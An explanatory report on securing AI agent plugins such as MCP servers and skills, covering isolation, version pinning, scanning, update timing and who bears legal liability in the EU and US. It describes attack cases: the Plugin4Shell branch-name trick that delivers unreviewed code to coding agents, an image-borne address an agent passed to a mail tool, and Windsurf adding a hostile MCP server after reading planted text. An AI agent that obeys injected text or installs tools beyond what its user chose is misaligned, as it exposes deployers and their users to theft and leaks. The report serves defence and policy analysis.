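A plugin's access limits what an attacker can gain by controlling it. AIR points out that an agent has all the access of the employee who runs it, and that plugins inherit this by default. A deployer can reduce a plugin's access by giving it its own credential with only the permissions it needs. For example, an agent that only reads bug reports can use a read-only GitHub token for one repository. If the plugin later becomes malicious, GitHub will still refuse everything else. Separate credentials also let the deployer revoke one without interrupting the other plugins.

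Limits hold best when something outside the plugin enforces them. The reference MCP server for Git has a --repository setting meant to confine it to one folder. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes how a .git file inside that folder let the server reach beyond it until the release of 28 October 2026. Deployers who relied on the setting were exposed until they updated. An operating system account with access to only that folder would not have depended on the server's own check.

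Some limits belong in the server's code, such as a list of addresses it may send mail to. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tested four models on simulated email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, and their attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs. They then hardened the servers, for example by checking sensitive inputs before acting on them. In one case, an image contained the attacker's address, and the agent passed that address to a tool as a destination. The original server accepted it, but the hardened one blocked it.

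Hardening also cut the number of risky features their checker found from 27 to 16. This doesn't show how much safer a deployer would be, because the checker didn't count successful attacks. Few small organisations could make such changes, because they would have to edit somebody else's code and repeat the work after each update.

### Isolating the plugin

Isolation means running a plugin in an environment that contains only what it needs, so that hostile or faulty code can't reach the rest of the machine. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* recommends running MCP servers in a container, a separate user account or a virtual machine. The non-profit security group OWASP also advises limiting network access in *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* (2025). The security company Bishop Fox built a harmless tool that prints the data it can collect on a machine, to show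 what a local MCP server could read without a sandbox.

Isolation protects only what is outside the isolated environment. A mail plugin in a container can still send the deployer's mail, and a database plugin still holds the database password. If a deployer gives the container access to their whole home folder, the container protects very little.

Some plugins can't run in an environment of their own. A wrapper plugin runs inside WordPress, so the deployer can only separate the whole site from other systems. A skill is text that an agent follows using the agent's own access, so the deployer has to isolate the agent. Trent (2026) argues in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that people should treat coding agents in general as untrusted code. An isolated agent is less convenient because it can't use the user's files and logins unless the user supplies them.

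No one seems to have compared break-ins at organisations that do and don't isolate agent plugins. The closest evidence is from the ClawHub study, where starting skills without a shell cut successful attacks from 92 to ten, but only a host's developer can make that change.

### Pinning

Pinning a plugin to a specific version protects a deployer from later changes only if the host installs exactly that version and the pin also covers the other packages the plugin installs. In 2026 researchers found failures of both kinds.

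#### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents install many plugins with Git, which gives each commit (saved version) a 40-character hash. A marketplace reviews one commit and records its hash. Every agent that installs the plugin should then receive that commit.

AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the right commit but did not check that they had received it. A Git branch, which is a line of development within a project, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If the same text matches both a branch and a commit, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore use the approved hash as a branch name, put other code in that branch and make it the default. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the approved commit. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw with a different branch name.

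The fix is one line of code that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the four companies in June and published it on 17 September. The table shows the status on 27 September.

| Coding agent | Fixed in | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Fixed, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | Fixed, with an entry in the changelog |
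| GitHub Copilot | – | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | – | Google will not fix it and is retiring the product for most users |

The flaw had no CVE identifier when AIR published it, so a scanner that relies on CVEs would not have warned anyone to update.

Far fewer agents were probably at real risk than the millions in AIR's headline. The attacker needs control of a plugin's repository, and the main form of the attack works only on plugins hosted outside GitHub, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. Copilot users can avoid this form by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub. This does not protect Gemini CLI users, because GitHub accepts the branch name used in the variant that targets them.

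#### Corelight's tests

The packages an MCP server depends on can change even when the server's own version is fixed. Zorz (2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight on an administrator's workstation in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. One server, pinned to a single release, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption.

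The cause was uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages. The server's maintainer had published a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the server needs, but uvx did not use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it selected the packages from PyPI again. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy, but the store still held 19 builds of the same release.

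Corelight examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The sample is small and not random, so the share may differ for MCP servers in general.

New dependencies are usually harmless, but attackers do hijack them. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes malicious versions of 18 popular npm packages, including debug and chalk. MCP's official TypeScript library depends indirectly on some of the hijacked packages, so a deployer could have installed them with an MCP server without knowing it. In one week, the servers on Corelight's workstation connected over 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems, so a hijacked package there could have reached those systems too.

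Corelight also tried freezing five servers completely. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file, started it without a launcher and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their packages never changed.

#### What pinning costs

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured the effect of pinning on 20,000 JavaScript projects. The study worked out which packages npm would have installed on five dates over a year, first with each project's real settings and then with every direct dependency pinned. It then counted the links through which a new release could still arrive automatically.

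Pinning reduced these links only slightly, from an average of 432 per project to 428. Most of a project's packages are dependencies of its dependencies, and other people decide whether to pin those. In the study's model, pinning changes the natural log of the number of links by −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n), where n is the number of packages in the project. For a project the size of Corelight's server (69 packages), that is about 15% fewer links. The effect reaches zero at 498 packages, and in larger projects pinning adds links. If two packages require different exact versions of a third, npm installs both, each with its own dependencies.

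The rise above 498 packages is specific to npm, and Corelight's server was written in Python. He et al. expect pinning to have little effect in most other package systems, but not to cause harm.

The study recommends that people who run an application use a lock file, which fixes the version of every direct and indirect dependency. An npm package cannot pass its lock file on to the projects that use it, so each deployer has to make their own. Corelight's frozen servers are an example.

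Frozen software also stops receiving fixes. In the simulation, the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70 per project when nobody updated the pinned versions. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those uvx would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, checks his own servers for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning. Bishop Fox recommends keeping an internal registry of approved plugins and reviewing each one again before changing its pinned version. A small firm might manage this for two or three important servers, but probably not for thirty.

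### Delaying updates

An update may fix a flaw that attackers are about to exploit, or it may itself be malicious. Installing it at once protects against the first danger, and waiting a day gives other people time to discover the second. The better choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the update fixes a flaw that somebody will attack on the deployer's system.
- F is the share of those attacks that begin during the wait.
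- m is the chance that the update is malicious.
- G is the chance that somebody catches a malicious update before the wait ends.

Suppose either kind of attack would cause the deployer the same loss, L. Updating at once has an expected loss of m × L. Waiting has an expected loss of p × F × L from the unfixed flaw, plus m × (1 − G) × L from malicious updates that nobody catches in time. Waiting is therefore better when m × G is greater than p × F.

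F is about one half for a 24-hour wait, because Patchstack found that attackers targeted about half of the high-impact flaws in WordPress within a day. This probably overstates the danger to a given site, since Patchstack recorded the first attack across all sites. The other numbers in the table are illustrative assumptions, with m set at one in 10,000 and G at 80% throughout.

| Update | p | F | Attacks during the wait, per 100,000 updates | Malicious updates avoided, per 100,000 | Better choice |
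|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a published, severe flaw in a WordPress plugin | 20% | 50% | 10,000 | 8 | Update at once |
| WordPress plugin update, contents unknown | 0.1% | 50% | 50 | 8 | Update at once |
| WordPress plugin update that seems to add only features | 0.01% | 50% | 5 | 8 | Wait |
| Update to an MCP server on a laptop, contents unknown | 0.1% | 5% | 5 | 8 | Wait |

The last row uses a much lower F because an attacker can't send requests straight to a server on someone's laptop. A sensible policy would therefore be to install security fixes immediately and delay other updates by a day or so. But this requires someone to read the release notes, which can leave out a fix, as Claude Code's did.

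The close results in the table depend heavily on G. Wordfence found the back door in a WordPress plugin in July 2026 about two hours after it appeared, so waiting a day would have avoided it. But He and colleagues cite an earlier study in which malicious packages stayed available for an average of 209 days. If G were only 20%, waiting would avoid two malicious updates per 100,000, and updating at once would be better in all four rows.

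The losses may also differ, because a malicious update gives the attacker access to everything the plugin can reach, while many flaws give them less. In the second row, waiting makes sense only if a malicious update would do more than six times as much damage as an exploited flaw. That is quite possible for a plugin that holds a company's cloud passwords.

WordPress.org already holds back each release for several hours, so a site owner gains less by adding a delay. MCP servers that start through a launcher have no such wait by default, so a short delay could do more good there.

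### Scanning

Running a scanner often takes only minutes, but interpreting the results takes much longer. The dependency scan of ClawHub flagged 1,555 skills, but an attacker could reach the flaw through the agent in only 47 of them. A deployer with no security staff might investigate 33 flagged skills to find one with a flaw an attacker could reach.

Scanners also miss some risks entirely. Hao and Tan's checker reads an MCP server's tool descriptions and input formats without running the server. On four common mistakes, such as letting a tool send data to any address, it scored 0.727, where 1 means it found every case and raised no false alarms. It could not detect two other mistakes, private data passing from one tool to another and text in an image controlling a tool, because they appear only when an agent uses the tools. The researchers had to record what happened during each run to find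 them.

Scanning is more useful for rejecting bad plugins than for approving good ones. Every scanner that AIR tried rated its brand-landingpage skill safe, because the part that AIR later changed was on a web page. Comparing hashes, as mcp-lock does, shows only whether a package has changed, and it doesn't raise false alarms about code that merely looks dangerous.

### Firewall rules

A web application firewall blocks requests to a website that look like attacks. Many hosting companies include one, so it costs a small site owner little or nothing. Patchstack tested such defences in 2025 by attacking WordPress sites at popular hosting companies. The defences blocked 12% of the attacks in the first test, which used vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit. They blocked 26% in a second test, which used a wider range of vulnerabilities, including some not specific to WordPress.

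The two tests used different attacks, so the rise from 12% to 26% does not show that the defences improved. Similar combinations of products also performed very differently across hosts, probably because the companies had configured them differently. Patchstack benefits from poor results because it sells a competing product that adds a rule for each known vulnerability. It did not report separate results for AI plugins.

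General firewalls will probably do badly against the flaws that matter most in wrapper plugins. When a plugin fails to check permissions, an attacker can send an ordinary request from an ordinary account, so the firewall sees nothing suspicious to block. Patchstack found that attackers exploited this kind of flaw more than any other in 2025. Seven of the 18 recent AI Engine flaws are of this kind.

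A firewall also does little to change whether a site should wait to install an update. If it blocked 26% of attacks, the 50 attacks in the second row of the table would fall to 37, still far more than the eight malicious updates that waiting would avoid. A firewall rule written for the particular flaw could change the answer, but only if someone writes it and the site receives it in time.

For an MCP server on a laptop, rules on outgoing connections are more useful, because the danger is usually that data leaves the machine. A deployer can list the addresses a server needs and block the rest, although a tool that fetches web pages needs access to almost any address. A list that covered the agent running the math-calculator skill would have stopped the skill from connecting to its author's machine. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent copies of the deployer's messages through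 the same mail service as the originals.

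## Who the law holds responsible

Deployers choose most of their security controls, but the law requires some and determines who pays when controls fail. A duty is something a person must do beforehand, such as fixing known flaws, and an authority can penalise them for neglecting it even if nobody is harmed. Liability is the obligation to compensate someone for harm. After an incident, one person can be fined for neglecting a duty while another has to pay for the damage.

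The European Union has broad laws on duties and liability relating to software. Regulations apply directly in every member state, while directives take effect through national laws.

| EU law | What it governs | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) | Duties of those who supply software and connected devices commercially | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
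| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Compensation for people harmed by defective products | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) | Security duties of larger organisations in important sectors | National laws due by October 2024 |
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | Duties of those who supply or use AI systems | Duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 in the original text, with a delay proposed in November 2025 |

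### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most of its duties on manufacturers, meaning anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. One person working alone can be a manufacturer, even of a free product. But the Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so whether it covers a free plugin depends largely on what counts as commercial supply.

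The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, list several signs that a project is commercial, including charging a price, using the software to make money from other services, and requiring users to hand over personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security or compatibility. The author of a free chatbot plugin that works only if the user agrees to share visitors' email addresses for marketing could therefore be a manufacturer. Regular releases and financial support from companies do not by themselves make a project commercial.

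In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance that is more lenient toward small developers than the recitals of the EU Cyber Resilience Act suggest. The recitals treat donations that exceed a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guidance accepts a donation link even when donations exceed costs, unless users effectively have to donate to get access. Developers can also sell support separately, as some at curl do, without becoming manufacturers of the free software.

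The guidance is not binding. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A maintainer who earns a good living from donations therefore has a strong argument that the Act does not apply to them, but cannot be certain.

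#### Free and paid versions of the same plugin

Many wrapper plugins have a free version and a paid one. Whoever sells the paid version is its manufacturer. Under the guidance, the free version does not count as being on the market, even if its code is almost the same. An individual who publishes the free version has no duties for it, but a company that does so has the lighter duties of an open-source software steward.

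This distinction matters for AI Engine. The Act covers products supplied to the EU market wherever their makers live, so the seller of the paid version will be a manufacturer even though Jordy Meow works in Tokyo. For the free version, responsibility under the Act depends on whether Meow publishes it as an individual or through a company, even though the code and its flaws would be the same.

#### Stewards, contributors and registries

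A steward is a company, foundation or other legal person that gives sustained support to the development of particular open-source products meant for commercial use, and keeps those products viable. A private individual cannot be one. Stewards must write a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in the products they help to develop. Authorities cannot fine them for breaking these rules. A foundation that maintains a widely used MCP library could well qualify as a steward.

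People who contribute code to a project they do not control have no duties under the Act. Hosting open-source software in a public repository or package manager does not count as supplying it commercially, so a registry does not become a distributor just by listing free plugins.

#### Agent plugins that may fall outside the Act

The Act defines software as computer code, which the European Commission's draft guidance explains as either machine code or instructions written in a programming language. A text-only skill written in plain English is neither, so it is probably not software, although no court has ruled on the question. If such skills are not software, more than half of ClawHub's skills fall outside the Act for that reason alone.

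Remote MCP servers may fall outside the Act. It covers software that users obtain and run themselves, but not software they only access over a network, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An exception covers remote processing that an installed product needs to work and that the product's maker provides. If a plugin maker sells an MCP server that needs the maker's own cloud service, the Act covers both. It usually does not cover a remote server run by someone unconnected with the maker. The same goes for the model provider behind a wrapper plugin, because the plugin's maker did not develop the model service.

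### What manufacturers must do about other people's code

A firm that builds a free plugin into its own product cannot pass its duties to the plugin's author. The Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that outside components, including open-source components never supplied commercially, do not compromise their products.

The appropriate level of diligence depends on the risk. The recitals suggest checking for a CE marking (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules), looking at the component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases, or running further security tests. A hobbyist's plugin will not normally have a CE marking, and databases often miss flaws in little-used plugins. A firm that wants to bundle a small skill will therefore learn most by testing it.

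If the firm finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the fix with the maintainer. This could reduce maintainers' unpaid work, since a repair that takes a day might instead take an hour or two of checking and releasing the firm's patch. The maintainer does not have to accept the patch.

Manufacturers must also keep a list of the components in their products, but it has to cover only top-level dependencies. That is a low standard for skills, which often get packages only through other skills. A firm that bundled such a skill could meet the requirement with a list that left those packages out.

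Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and must provide security updates free of charge in most cases. Where feasible, they must release those updates separately from new features, which would help deployers who want to install fixes at once and delay other updates by a day. Authorities can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules.

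Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties until their makers substantially modify them. A security fix usually doesn't count as a substantial modification, but a new feature often does, for example if it adds a new kind of input. A commercial plugin that gains features every month will therefore lose its exemption quickly, while an abandoned one could keep it indefinitely. Even after a substantial modification, the maker does not have to bring the whole older product into compliance, according to Orrick.

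### Reporting since September 2026

Manufacturers already have to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. These duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover old products as well as new ones. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the online platform for these notices, launched by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was live by 14 September.

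| Notice | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The platform sends each notice to a national incident response team and, in most cases, to ENISA at the same time. A developer outside the EU with no representative, importer or distributor there reports to the member state where, as far as the developer can tell, most users live.

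The duty does not cover a flaw that only a researcher has found. Most of the vulnerabilities that Padilla or Li and colleagues reported would not have triggered it, because nobody had seen an attacker use them. The duty can cover a hijacked release, because the Act counts an incident as severe if it can put malicious code into a product or its users' systems. The back door that someone added to the WordPress plugin Advanced Responsive Video Embedder in July 2026 would qualify if it were added now and the plugin's maker were a manufacturer.

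Authorities cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can fine them for missing the 72-hour one.

From 11 December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to have a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact address for vulnerability reports. Plugins already on the market by then have to comply only after a substantial modification. Patchstack wrote in February 2026 that every commercial WordPress plugin would need a vulnerability disclosure programme by law that year to reach European users. It had the wrong date, probably because the Act's reporting duty did begin in 2026. Patchstack also advertises its disclosure service as a way to comply with the Act, so it gains if developers think the deadline has passed.

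### Who pays for damage in the EU

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The Cyber Resilience Act does not itself set out who must compensate victims.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the new directive extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to pass their own laws. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

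The directive covers some plugins that the Cyber Resilience Act does not. One of the directive's recitals, as published on the legal site Lexaris, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or as an online service, so a commercial remote MCP server can be a product. But the recital excludes information and mere source code, and a text-only skill looks more like information than a program.

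The directive does not cover free and open-source software if its author develops or supplies it non-commercially. According to a chart from the privacy association IAPP (2024), supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. If a firm builds a hobbyist's free component into a product it sells, someone injured by a defect in that component can claim from the firm but not from the hobbyist. The firm usually cannot recover the money from the hobbyist, because the component's licence disclaims liability.

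Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work. Someone might have a claim if a defect in a commercial agent plugin made an agent delete their family photographs. Financial losses and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. These limits exclude most of the typical consequences of a flawed AI plugin, such as a stolen API key, a hijacked company website or a leaked conversation.

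Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the controller is responsible for keeping personal data secure. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, typically the one that deployed the plugin. Victims of a leak can claim compensation from the controller unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the leak. A small clinic could therefore owe compensation for a leak through a plugin even if the plugin's author owes nothing.

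### What the AI Act and NIS2 require of deployers

The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is therefore not a deployer, but a clinic that uses a chatbot set up by its web agency is, even if nobody at the clinic touched the installation.

Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used to sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Deployers of these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

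Under the AI Act, a chatbot that books appointments is very unlikely to be high-risk, but one that decides how urgently patients need emergency care would be. A clinic that repurposed an ordinary chatbot to make those decisions would also become its provider, the Act's term for the party that supplies an AI system, and take on much heavier duties.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates may have changed, so it is worth checking the current consolidated text.

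Article 25(4) of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools or components for it, so that the provider gets the information it needs to comply. The rule exempts people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. The author of an open-source MCP server therefore does not have to give the provider documents or technical help. The provider must still meet its own duties, so it has to examine the server without that help or choose another.

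NIS2 applies mainly to organisations with 50 or more employees in sectors such as health, energy and digital infrastructure. They must manage the security of their supply chains, taking into account each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and security practices. It is unclear whether a stranger who gave away a plugin counts as a supplier, but this probably makes little difference in practice because the organisation must manage risks to its own systems wherever they come from. According to recitals in the Cyber Resilience Act, any organisation can demand stricter security than the Act requires when it buys software.

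### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act that makes software suppliers fix vulnerabilities. Federal agencies can demand security assurances from companies that sell to them, but this affects few plugin authors. Other federal rules mostly concern organisations that hold people's data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has brought many cases against companies with poor data security. Log4j is a free logging library maintained largely by volunteers. In January 2022, after researchers found a severe flaw in it, the FTC warned companies that used the library, not the volunteers, that it might take action against those that failed to protect consumers from the flaw.

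Health privacy rules under the 1996 law HIPAA cover most clinics. A clinic must assess the risks to its electronic patient records and have a written contract with any business that handles those records on its behalf. If patients type symptoms into a chatbot, the clinic would generally need such a contract with the model provider. The contract is easy to overlook because entering an API key in a plugin's settings takes only a minute.

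Every state requires organisations to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak, and some also set security standards. New York's SHIELD Act, for example, makes the business that holds the data responsible for using reasonable safeguards and choosing service providers that can maintain them.

Contracts and the law of negligence decide most remaining questions about who pays. A web agency's contract may require it to keep a client's plugins up to date, or may exclude that work. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care and caused damage by failing to take it. Many courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. This would prevent a website owner from recovering the cost of a large bill for AI model usage from a plugin author.

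Open-source licences add another barrier to holding authors liable. The MIT licence, a popular choice for agent plugins, supplies software "as is" and excludes the author's liability. The GNU General Public Licence, common among WordPress plugins, does much the same as far as the law allows. These terms affect people who use the software under the licence. A patient whose records leaked never accepted the terms, but would still have to show that the author owed the patient a duty of care. No American court appears to have held an unpaid maintainer liable for an accidental flaw in free code.

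A licence will not protect someone who plants malicious code on purpose. US federal computer crime law covers knowingly sending code that damages other people's computers, and EU countries have similar offences.

### Four cases

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a free chatbot plugin and a free skill. A web agency installs the plugin on a clinic's website, and a software firm includes the skill in a product it sells.

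| Who | Duty beforehand in the EU | Liability afterwards in the EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Secure patient data under the GDPR, plus NIS2 if it is large enough. No duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | To patients for leaked data, unless it proves it was not responsible | HIPAA, state breach laws and negligence |
| Web agency | Unclear under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a manufacturer if it sells the plugin under its own name | To the clinic under their contract, and to injured people if it is the manufacturer | Contract and negligence, plus HIPAA if it handles patient data |
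| Software firm | Reporting since September 2026, and full manufacturer duties from December 2027 | To injured people for defects in its product, including the skill | Contract, FTC action and, for injuries, product liability or negligence claims |
| Hobbyist | None, unless the supply is commercial | None under the Product Liability Directive, but national law may cover deliberate harm | Very little for accidental flaws, because of licence terms and the lack of a clear duty |

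The software firm has the clearest position. A text-only skill might not count as software by itself, but the duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product, so the firm is responsible for the skill too.

The agency's position is the hardest to settle. If it hosts the website and the clinic only logs in, the arrangement looks like a remote service, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover. If it installs the plugin on the clinic's own server for a fee, a regulator could argue that the agency has supplied the plugin commercially, even though the hobbyist who wrote it did not. The agency could reply that it sold only its labour, and that the clinic received the plugin free under the hobbyist's licence.

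Changing the plugin would strengthen the regulator's case. The Act treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially as the manufacturer of the changed part, or of the whole product if the change affects its overall security. An agency that rewrites the chatbot's sign-in code for several clients could easily meet that test.

The clinic cannot tell patients to take a claim for leaked data to the agency instead. It can recover some of the cost from the agency if their contract makes the agency responsible for updates and the agency can afford to pay. Many small clinics probably have an invoice for building the site but no agreement about who maintains it.

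## Should the deployer answer for the plugin?

Privacy law already makes some deployers pay for a leak through someone else's plugin, but whether they should have to is a separate question. That question matters most when the person harmed had no part in choosing the plugin, such as a patient who typed symptoms into a clinic's chatbot. Answering for a plugin here means compensating such people even though someone else wrote the faulty code. The argument for making deployers do this has five premises.

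1. If losses stay with the people who suffer them, nobody who could prevent the losses has enough reason to do so.
2. Unpaid maintainers cannot pay for the losses, and would stop publishing if they had to.
3. Registries cannot inspect everything.
4. The deployer chooses the plugin, grants its permissions and benefits from it.
5. The deployer can reduce the risk most cheaply.

Therefore, the deployer should answer for the plugin.

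Premises 2 and 3 exclude maintainers and registries, so the argument works partly by elimination. But it does not consider the company that makes the host, such as a coding agent that loads plugins, or any firm that builds the plugin into a product it sells.

### The least-cost avoider

Premise 5 relies on an idea from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who published *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970. Calabresi thought accident law should keep the total cost of accidents low. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, divide that total into three parts. Primary costs are the injuries plus whatever people spend on avoiding them. Secondary costs arise when a loss falls heavily on one person instead of lightly on many. Tertiary costs are the costs of courts and administration.

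On this view, the loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them and act on the result. That party is strictly liable, meaning it pays even if it was not careless.

Under the negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, by contrast, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Calabresi's approach should make cases cheaper to settle, because the court only has to decide who was best placed to make this comparison beforehand, instead of making it after each accident.

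Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 Italian case in which a girl was hurt when she fell against a glass wall in her school's gym. The Venice court held the school's side liable, partly because it could control the risk, pay for precautions and insure against accidents. The girl could have protected herself only by missing the class, and a patient using a clinic's chatbot is in much the same position.

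The author of a free plugin also seems a poor candidate for strict liability under this theory. A manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents among its customers by raising its prices slightly, but a free plugin has no price to raise.

### Objections to the five premises

#### Deployers have losses of their own

In many known cases, the deployer is also a victim. A site owner loses control of the site or receives a large bill for AI usage, or an attacker steals the passwords on a developer's laptop. These people already have a reason to be careful, whatever the law requires.

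However, that reason covers only their own share of the loss. Suppose a two-person clinic runs a chatbot plugin, and each year attackers have a one in 200 chance of copying the messages of 3,000 patients. A breach costs the clinic $6,000 and the patients $50 each, or $150,000. For $200 a year, a web agency will install updates promptly and turn off unused features, which halves the risk. This saves the clinic an expected $15 a year and the patients $375, so a clinic that pays only for its own losses has no financial reason to buy the service. If the clinic also had to compensate its patients, the service would save it an expected $390 a year.

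Blood banking offers some historical support. Choi (2025) reports in *Tainted Source Code* that 48 US states passed laws shielding blood suppliers from strict liability. One low-cost way to remove hepatitis B from plasma dates from the late 1960s but was not in common use until the early 1980s. Victims could still sue for negligence, and the industry had other reasons for delay, so this is suggestive at most.

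The first premise therefore seems sound, but it would justify placing the loss on anyone who can prevent it, not just the deployer.

#### Not every maintainer is an unpaid volunteer

Some maintainers earn money from their plugins. Jordy Meow, for example, sells a paid version of AI Engine and could include the cost of insurance in its price. The simplest reply is to limit the second premise to maintainers who earn nothing from their plugins. EU law largely makes the same distinction.

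Choi objects even to that narrower version. American law is more lenient with people who donate food, but it generally expects charities and volunteers to take the same care as anyone else. Choi would likewise let victims sue people who donate careless code, and expects this to discourage casual amateurs. Choi thinks the main problem now is an excess of poor code rather than a shortage of free code.

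The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2023) takes the opposite view in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*. Sharma calls placing the burden on volunteers "as impractical as it is unfair", because it would drive away the code's maintainers. In one example, an employee of the games company Epic asked a volunteer to answer more than 100 security questions so that Epic could use his free software.

Choi's diagnosis fits ClawHub, where authors have published tens of thousands of skills and left many unchanged since the first release. But the threat of a lawsuit could easily discourage the wrong people, since a maintainer with savings and a public name has more to lose than a pseudonymous author with neither, and would probably stop first. Choi accepts that many authors have too little money to pay a court award, so victims would rarely collect much from them. Liability for authors might still improve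 some code, but it's a poor way to compensate patients.

#### Registries can do a lot without inspecting everything

Registries and code hosts can change a rule for all their users at once. In 2022 GitHub announced that people who contribute code would have to use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Choi cites GitHub's report that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied. No deployer could have made thousands of maintainers do this.

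Some inspection is also practical. Li and colleagues spent about two person-months on all their manual labelling, including 3,428 flagged cases from all of ClawHub. They recommend that registries check the pinned versions of a skill's dependencies when the skill is published. Choi would go further and make code hosts legally responsible for reasonable identity checks, code reviews and vulnerability scans.

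The best argument against making registries liable is that many of them are not rich companies. The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, warned in 2023 that an early draft of the Cyber Resilience Act might make it liable for products containing Python code, although it earned nothing from them. A registry that faced large claims might also shut out unknown authors, who could then share their plugins in places where nobody checks them. These are good reasons to limit registries' duties, but not to exempt them altogether.

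#### An agent may choose the plugin

The fourth premise assumes that a person made a choice. Trent points out that coding agents can load plugins and act on them with little or no human review. The coding assistant Windsurf added a hostile MCP server to its own configuration after reading planted text, so its user had chosen Windsurf but not that server.

A plugin's code can also change after the deployer has chosen it carefully. As AIR notes, the Plugin4Shell flaw meant that deployers who installed only reviewed plugins and pinned each one could still receive an attacker's code.

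One argument for holding the deployer responsible is that employers generally answer for harm their employees cause at work, even when they did not choose each action. A deployer who lets an agent install plugins is in a similar position. The comparison is fair if the host has a setting that requires approval for installs and the deployer has turned it off. It is much weaker if the host has no such setting or a flaw in the host bypasses it, since the deployer then had no practical way to supervise the agent.

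Companies other than the deployer also benefit from plugins. The model provider earns money from each call a wrapper plugin makes, and the maker of an agent gains customers when the agent works with thousands of free plugins. If benefit is a reason for bearing losses, it is also a reason for these companies to bear some.

#### Deployers are often not the cheapest avoiders

Reading code is the clearest counterexample to the fifth premise. AI Engine has about 120 releases a year. At ten minutes each, a programmer could read them all in 20 hours, which would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. The cost per site depends on how many sites share the result.

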